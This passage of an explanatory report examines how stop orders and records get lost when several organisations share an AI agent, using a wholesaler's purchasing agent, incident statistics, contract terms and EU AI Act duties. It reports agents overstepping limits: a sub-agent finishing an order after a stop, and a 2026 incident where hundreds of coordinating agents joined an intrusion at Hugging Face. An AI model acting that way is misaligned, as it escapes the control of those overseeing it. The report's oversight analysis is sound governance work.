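After a failed drill, the wholesaler should repair the fault and repeat the same drill before trying new ones. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the joint US guide advises organisations to take a similar step after a real incident and check that their strengthened controls would have caught it, for example by replaying what the agent did. If the one-cent payment went out in the drill, the next drill should begin with the same payment in the queue.

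## What gets lost when several organisations share responsibility for an agent?

When several organisations share an agent, a stop order can fail to reach some of them, and the right to see the records that would show whether it worked can also be lost. The model, the server, the tools and the data often belong to different companies, and each company can stop only its own part.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. A company that governs every agent in a system can stop any of them. A company that shares an environment with other organisations under agreed rules can stop only its own agents and depends on the others to stop theirs. On the open internet, there may be no common rules. The wholesaler is in all three situations, because it controls its purchasing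 agent, uses the supplier's portal under the supplier's terms, and has no agreement with a website where the agent buys something for the first time.

### Who can stop what, and who holds the records

Suppose a software firm rents computers from a cloud company and runs the sub-agent on them for the wholesaler. Seven kinds of party then have some control over the agent's work.

| Party | What it can stop | Records it holds | What it can't stop or see |
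|---|---|---|---|
| User: the purchasing manager | Whatever the controls on her screen reach | Her instructions and approvals | Work that the screen doesn't show |
| Deployer: the wholesaler | The harness, the purchasing agent's own keys, the office network | The harness log, the stop orders | The sub-agent's jobs, the queues at outside services |
| Operator of the sub-agent: the software firm | The sub-agent and its key | The sub-agent's log | A stop order that nobody has sent to it |
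| Model provider | Model output, for one customer or for all | Requests for output, and the replies | What the harness and the tools did with the output |
| Cloud host | The rented computers | When each computer ran, and perhaps its connections | What the work was for, and copies of the program elsewhere |
| Tool providers: the supplier's portal and the payment service | New requests, and queued ones that are not yet final | Orders, payments and refusals | Work at any other service |
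| Data processor: the host of the agent's memory | Further reading of the stored data | Access and deletion records | Copies that the agent has already taken |

Perez examines the same problem from the model down to the power supply and finds that no single party can halt everything. The program that runs an agent and the model it relies on are usually on different firms' servers. Shutting down the program's server leaves the model available to every other customer, and someone can restart the program elsewhere. Cutting the power may damage the logs an auditor needs.

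The party that notices a problem first often can't stop it. Banks, hospitals and airlines tend to encounter AI incidents before the model's provider does, as Perez points out, but they depend on that provider for an explanation. An airline can use its own engineers and flight data to confront an aircraft manufacturer with independent evidence, whereas a company that deploys an agent can't inspect the model in the same way. This matters more for finding out why an agent misbehaved than whether it stopped, because the wholesaler can read the payment service's log without access to the model.

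It may also be unclear who has the authority to act. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* raises the case of AI built into business software, which either the vendor or the customer's head of IT might be the one to shut down. If only the vendor can do so, the customer has to wait for the vendor to act, and if both can, each may assume that the other already has.

### How a stop order gets lost

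On the Tuesday described earlier, the manager issued her stop order at 14:06, but the supplier's portal accepted the sub-agent's key until 14:31. Ordinary contracts could explain the delay. Suppose the software firm has ten minutes to act on a stop notice from the wholesaler, and the portal's operator has fifteen minutes to act on one from the firm. If each uses all of its time, the portal accepts the key until 14:31, ten minutes past the wholesaler's deadline of 14:21, even though both companies have kept to their contracts.

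Response times add up when each company waits for the one before it. If the wholesaler had notified the portal directly at 14:06, the portal would have had to refuse the key by 14:21. But the key belongs to the software firm, so the supplier would have to agree in advance to accept the wholesaler's stop notice for it.

One of the companies along the way can also fail to pass the order on. If the order needs four hand-overs to reach the last company, and each independently works 95 per cent of the time, it gets there only 81 per cent of the time. The wholesaler may not realise this, because its own records show that it sent the order.

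A sub-agent can keep running after the agent supervising it has stopped, even if nobody makes a mistake. After 14:07 the purchasing agent no longer reads the sub-agent's results. The software firm sees a paying customer with jobs in the queue and has no reason to stop those jobs. The wholesaler's staff see "stopped" on the screen and have no reason to phone the firm. Each company is right about its own system, but the glove order still goes through at 14:20.

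The firm may also receive conflicting instructions. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that an organisation's agents have no settled chain of command when they conflict. The warehouse uses the same sub-agent, so its agent might request an urgent delivery of gloves at 14:15. The software firm can't know whether the purchasing manager's stop covers that request. Someone at the wholesaler has to decide beforehand whether a stop applies to a department, to a product or to everything the sub-agent does.

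### How the records get lost

Even if every organisation keeps its records, an auditor may not be able to link them reliably. Suppose the harness records the glove order as job 77, the software firm records it as task 19 and the portal records it as order 5512. An auditor can match the three entries only by time and quantity. If the warehouse also ordered 200 boxes of gloves that afternoon, the auditor may be unable to tell which order relied on purchasing's permission, and therefore whether purchasing's work had stopped as claimed.

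In other cases the record exists but the auditor has no right to it. The wholesaler's contract may entitle it to the sub-agent's log, but it has no contract with the cloud company, whose customer is the software firm. The supplier may keep its portal log private if it is arguing with the wholesaler over who pays for the gloves. A controller's right to inspect its data processors, described earlier, doesn't cover an order log that contains no personal data.

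People outside all of these companies have even less access. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that an agent's operator can hold a complete technical record of an action while the person affected has no notice of it, no reference number and no way to have it corrected. Reports to the authorities don't fill this gap. According to Perez, California requires large AI developers to report incidents but exempts those reports from its public-records law, and New York will do the same when its reporting duty starts in January 2027.

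*Law at the Speed of AI* explains that the protocols connecting agents can show that an agent existed and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave the permission had the authority to do so. For example, the portal's log might show a valid key at 14:20, but not whether the wholesaler or the software firm has to pay for the gloves.

Responsibility can also lapse over time. If the manager who set up the purchasing agent leaves in May and the contract with the software firm ends in June, the wholesaler may assume that the firm has closed the account at the portal, while the firm regards the account as the wholesaler's. Perhaps nobody at either company knows how many keys the agent had. *AI Debris* describes how responsibility for a withdrawn system can remain divided among vendors, developers, managers and data suppliers, and argues that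 organisations avoid settling who is responsible in order to limit legal and reputational damage.

That paper's best-documented case concerns a risk-scoring system, not an agent. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims, and a parliamentary inquiry later found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but government reports from that year indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Establishing who was to blame was not enough to get all the victims compensated. Similarly, a company that retires an agent needs someone responsible for the agent's open orders and stored data, even when nobody disputes whose agent it was.

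### Two shutdowns in the summer of 2026

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how knowledge, control and records can be split between organisations. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity. At that point Hugging Face didn't know where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez.

During those four days, Hugging Face knew about the intrusion and could defend its own systems, but it couldn't stop the agents at their source. OpenAI controlled the agents but had not yet connected them with the intrusion. Hugging Face could use its records to show that the activity on its own systems had ended, but not whether the same agents were still active elsewhere.

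The records were also divided. Hugging Face had evidence of what happened on its own computers, while OpenAI had the agents' messages. The initial account described a single system that strayed while pursuing its test objective. Reports published on 26 August, including an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, replaced that account with the finding that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face could hardly have established this from its own logs.

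*Law at the Speed of AI* reports that California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled the public about safety. A lawsuit can force companies to disclose records that outsiders could not otherwise demand, but this one began four months after the intrusion.

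A stop can also reach too many people. A month earlier, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from everyone in response to a US order to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using them. The government had the authority to stop access but depended on Anthropic to do it, and Anthropic couldn't limit the stop to foreign nationals.

An outside auditor would struggle to check even this very visible stop. The government never published the order, so outsiders cannot compare its exact scope with what Anthropic did. The evidence for the order is also disputed. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

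Companies that had built agents on Fable 5 had no say in the decision and little time to prepare. Axios, which Perez cites, reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the model down. If the wholesaler's agent had depended on Fable 5, only the wholesaler and the services it used would have had records of the agent's unfinished work. The government did not address its order to any of them.

### What was missing in 1,213 incidents

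Most AI systems that cause reported harm are not stopped while the harm is happening. Perez coded 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms that a non-profit compiles from published reports. He set aside 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. The AI system was stopped in 241 of the remaining 1,213. His definition of a stop excludes apologies, later repairs, lawsuits and product withdrawals made after the harm was complete.

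| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

For example, Microsoft itself decided to withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist messages. An agency order grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Technical cut-offs, which the term "kill switch" suggests, were the least common kind of stop.

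Perez also recorded whether anyone could have stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 cases, someone had a usable stop and did not use it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but absent, because the authority to require the technology's use was missing (506 cases) or the technology itself was missing (126 cases). He found no case in which a stop was impossible in principle.

The wholesaler had a similar gap in authority on Tuesday. The portal was technically able to refuse the sub-agent's key at 14:07, but nobody at the wholesaler had the right to demand that it do so. Perez notes that such authority can come from a contract or a statute, so a company doesn't have to wait for new laws to close such a gap.

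The balance was reversed for agentic systems, which Perez defined as systems that pursue an objective over several steps with limited human supervision. In 35 incidents involving these systems, a stop was possible but absent, and technology was missing in 30 of them. But 15 of the 30 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots. Only 6 involved software agents, too few to support a conclusion about agents like the wholesaler's.

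Agentic systems were also stopped more often, in 32 per cent of incidents, compared with 23 per cent for systems that assist a human decision and 18 per cent for the rest. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous.

#### How two language models coded the incidents

Perez used two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to classify the incidents. Each read the same reports on every incident, without seeing the other's answers, and applied definitions he had written beforehand. In 80 per cent of incidents, the models agreed on what stopped the system. They agreed on whether a stop would have been feasible in only 60 per cent. Perez settled some disagreements himself and the rest by rules he had registered publicly before applying them to the full set. If those rules did not settle a case,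 he chose the answer that went against his thesis.

The finding that most systems were not stopped is fairly robust. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 82.6 per cent involved no stop. But two models can make the same mistake. Perez checked 24 cases on which they had agreed, choosing mostly difficult ones, and changed the coding in five.

The split between missing authority and missing technology is much less certain, because it depends on one of his definitions. He told the models to treat deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. He also accepted that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, which is a technical gap. Both models relied on this instruction in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical, technology would be missing in 375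 of the 632 cases and authority in only 257.

The database can't show how often stops fail, because it contains only reported incidents, and a stop that prevented harm is unlikely to be reported. Perez's categories also record what ended a system's deployment but not whether jobs it had already handed to others continued. An incident counted as stopped could therefore include a payment that went out two hours later.

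### The EU AI Act sets out who must be told

European law handles shared responsibility mainly by requiring organisations to notify each other and the authorities. If the wholesaler suspended its recruitment agent, which is a high-risk system, because of a risk to people's rights, it would have to inform the provider or distributor and the supervising authority. After a serious incident, it would have to inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. A provider that corrects or withdraws a system has to inform its distributors and deployers. Providers have between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident to the authority, depending on its type. Perez observes that the Act sets the order in which the parties are told but not the order in which they act, and that it doesn't require any of them to confirm that the system has stopped running.

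The duty to act can also move away from the company able to act. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its provider. If the wholesaler rebrands a recruitment agent that a vendor still runs on its own servers, the wholesaler takes over the provider's duties, but the vendor keeps the controls. Those duties include withdrawing or disabling the system if it breaches the Act. The vendor must still provide information and reasonable technical access, but the Act requires these mainly for the assessment that a system must pass before it goes on the market. The two companies can allocate the duties differently by contract.

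Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act would be a natural place for rules on stopping. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools, services and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. It doesn't cover what they must do for each other when the system has to stop, but they could add this to the same agreement.

Courts have begun to decide who is responsible for automated systems, though not who has to stop them. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites two decisions from 2024. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In the United States, a federal court allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employer's legal agent. A company that deploys an AI agent therefore can't count on avoiding liability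 by blaming the software, and the vendor may be liable too.

### What a buyer can find out in advance

Developers publish little about how to stop their agents. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a review of thirty deployed systems, found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related items it checked, according to Perez. Twenty-five of the thirty agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and there was almost nothing on oversight or stop features. These figures measure only disclosure, since an agent may have a good stop control that its developer hasn't described.

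Shi and DiFranzo found a similar pattern in 63 public documents about agent systems, most of them research papers. The table shows how many documents clearly described each function.

| Function | Documents, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent gets access to tools | 40 |
| Traces that record what the agent did | 37 |
| Where a person or rule can stop it before an action | 6 |
| A check that is independent of the agent | 4 |
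| How to recover from a wrong action | 2 |
| How an affected person can challenge an action | 1 |

The sample doesn't represent the whole field, because the documents were chosen for their technical detail. Even from these documents, a buyer could usually learn that a system keeps a record, but not when anyone can intervene. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a detailed record can then become a substitute for control, because users discover errors only when it is too late to stop them.

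They suggest following a single action from the permission behind it to the remedy if it goes wrong. Before signing a contract, the wholesaler could pick one test order for gloves and ask each company to show who authorised the order, where the company recorded it, who could have stopped it before it became final, who checked the result, and how the wholesaler could reverse or dispute it. If the software firm can name its task but the portal can't find the matching order, the wholesaler knows before signing that no identifier links the two.

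### Contract terms and hand-over rules

Perez proposes that every party whose cooperation is needed to stop an agent agree to a binding interruption plan before the agent starts work. The wholesaler could write its part of the plan into its contract with the software firm. The following terms are invented examples.

| What the contract settles | Example |
|---|---|
| Who may order a stop | The purchasing manager or her deputy, by a signed message to a fixed address |
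| Time to act | The firm stops the sub-agent's purchasing jobs within five minutes, day or night |
| Confirmation | The firm lists every job it stopped, every job already finished and every job it couldn't stop |
| Onward notice | The wholesaler notifies the portal and the payment service itself, at the same time as the firm |
| Shared identifier | The purchasing agent's job number appears in every log entry and every order |
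| Records | The firm supplies its own log and the cloud company's log to the wholesaler's auditor within two working days |
| Change of staff or end of contract | Each side names a successor, and the firm hands over a list of open jobs and working keys |

A named owner for each hand-over prevents each company from assuming that the other is in charge. The contract should name a role, such as "head of purchasing", so that the duty doesn't leave with an employee. But the owner can end up absorbing the blame for an automated system without really controlling it. Perez recalls that Elish and Hwang coined the term "liability sponge" for such a person. If the head of purchasing is responsible for the payment queue, she needs her own login to the payment service and a deputy to cover her holidays.

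Letting several people order a stop makes stopping faster, but it also gives an impostor more people to impersonate. The software firm therefore has to check who sent the order and whether that person is authorised to stop this particular work. Perez argues that the agent should neither decide whether an order is valid nor be able to disable the mechanism that enforces it.

The company that runs the agent at the top of the chain is best placed to keep the records consistent. The wholesaler's purchasing agent creates each job, so the wholesaler can issue the identifier before anyone else handles the work. It can then check each week that the firm and the portal return the same identifier. Other companies may object that shared records reveal too much about their business. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each audience its own view of an action, linked by the same identifier. An auditor might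 see the times and permissions behind order 5512, while the supplier sees only the order and who authorised it.

Contracts work less well with companies that don't need to negotiate. A wholesaler of cleaning supplies probably can't persuade a large model provider or cloud company to change its standard terms. It can still choose services whose terms provide access to logs, or avoid letting an agent act on services that offer neither records nor a way to stop it. Staff also have to know which agents exist. In IT Brew, an executive of the security company DigiCert advises companies to list all their agents and divide them into small groups, so that they can withdraw access for some agents without stopping the rest.

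Voluntary cooperation has limits even when everyone wants the same result. When the Conficker worm began spreading in 2008, security companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because members would have left. Perez therefore wants a public authority to have the power to order infrastructure companies to interrupt a specified activity when serious harm is imminent. Each order would state its reasons, expire after a short time unless renewed, and set the conditions for resuming. The authority would still need a working contact at every company and a way to verify that each had complied.

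*Law at the Speed of AI* goes further and proposes a public register that ties every agent to a legally responsible person or company. Hugging Face could have used such a register to find out whose agents it was facing only if those agents had been registered and had identified themselves. The paper lists participants outside the scheme as one of the scheme's limits, and nobody has yet tested the scheme in practice.

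Perez also proposes delaying when certain actions become final, for example by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping a deletion recoverable. He would limit this to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait. A delay gives a stop order time to travel between companies, but someone still has to act before it ends. On Tuesday the payment service held the invoice for almost two hours after the manager's order, but the wholesaler had given nobody the job of cancelling it.
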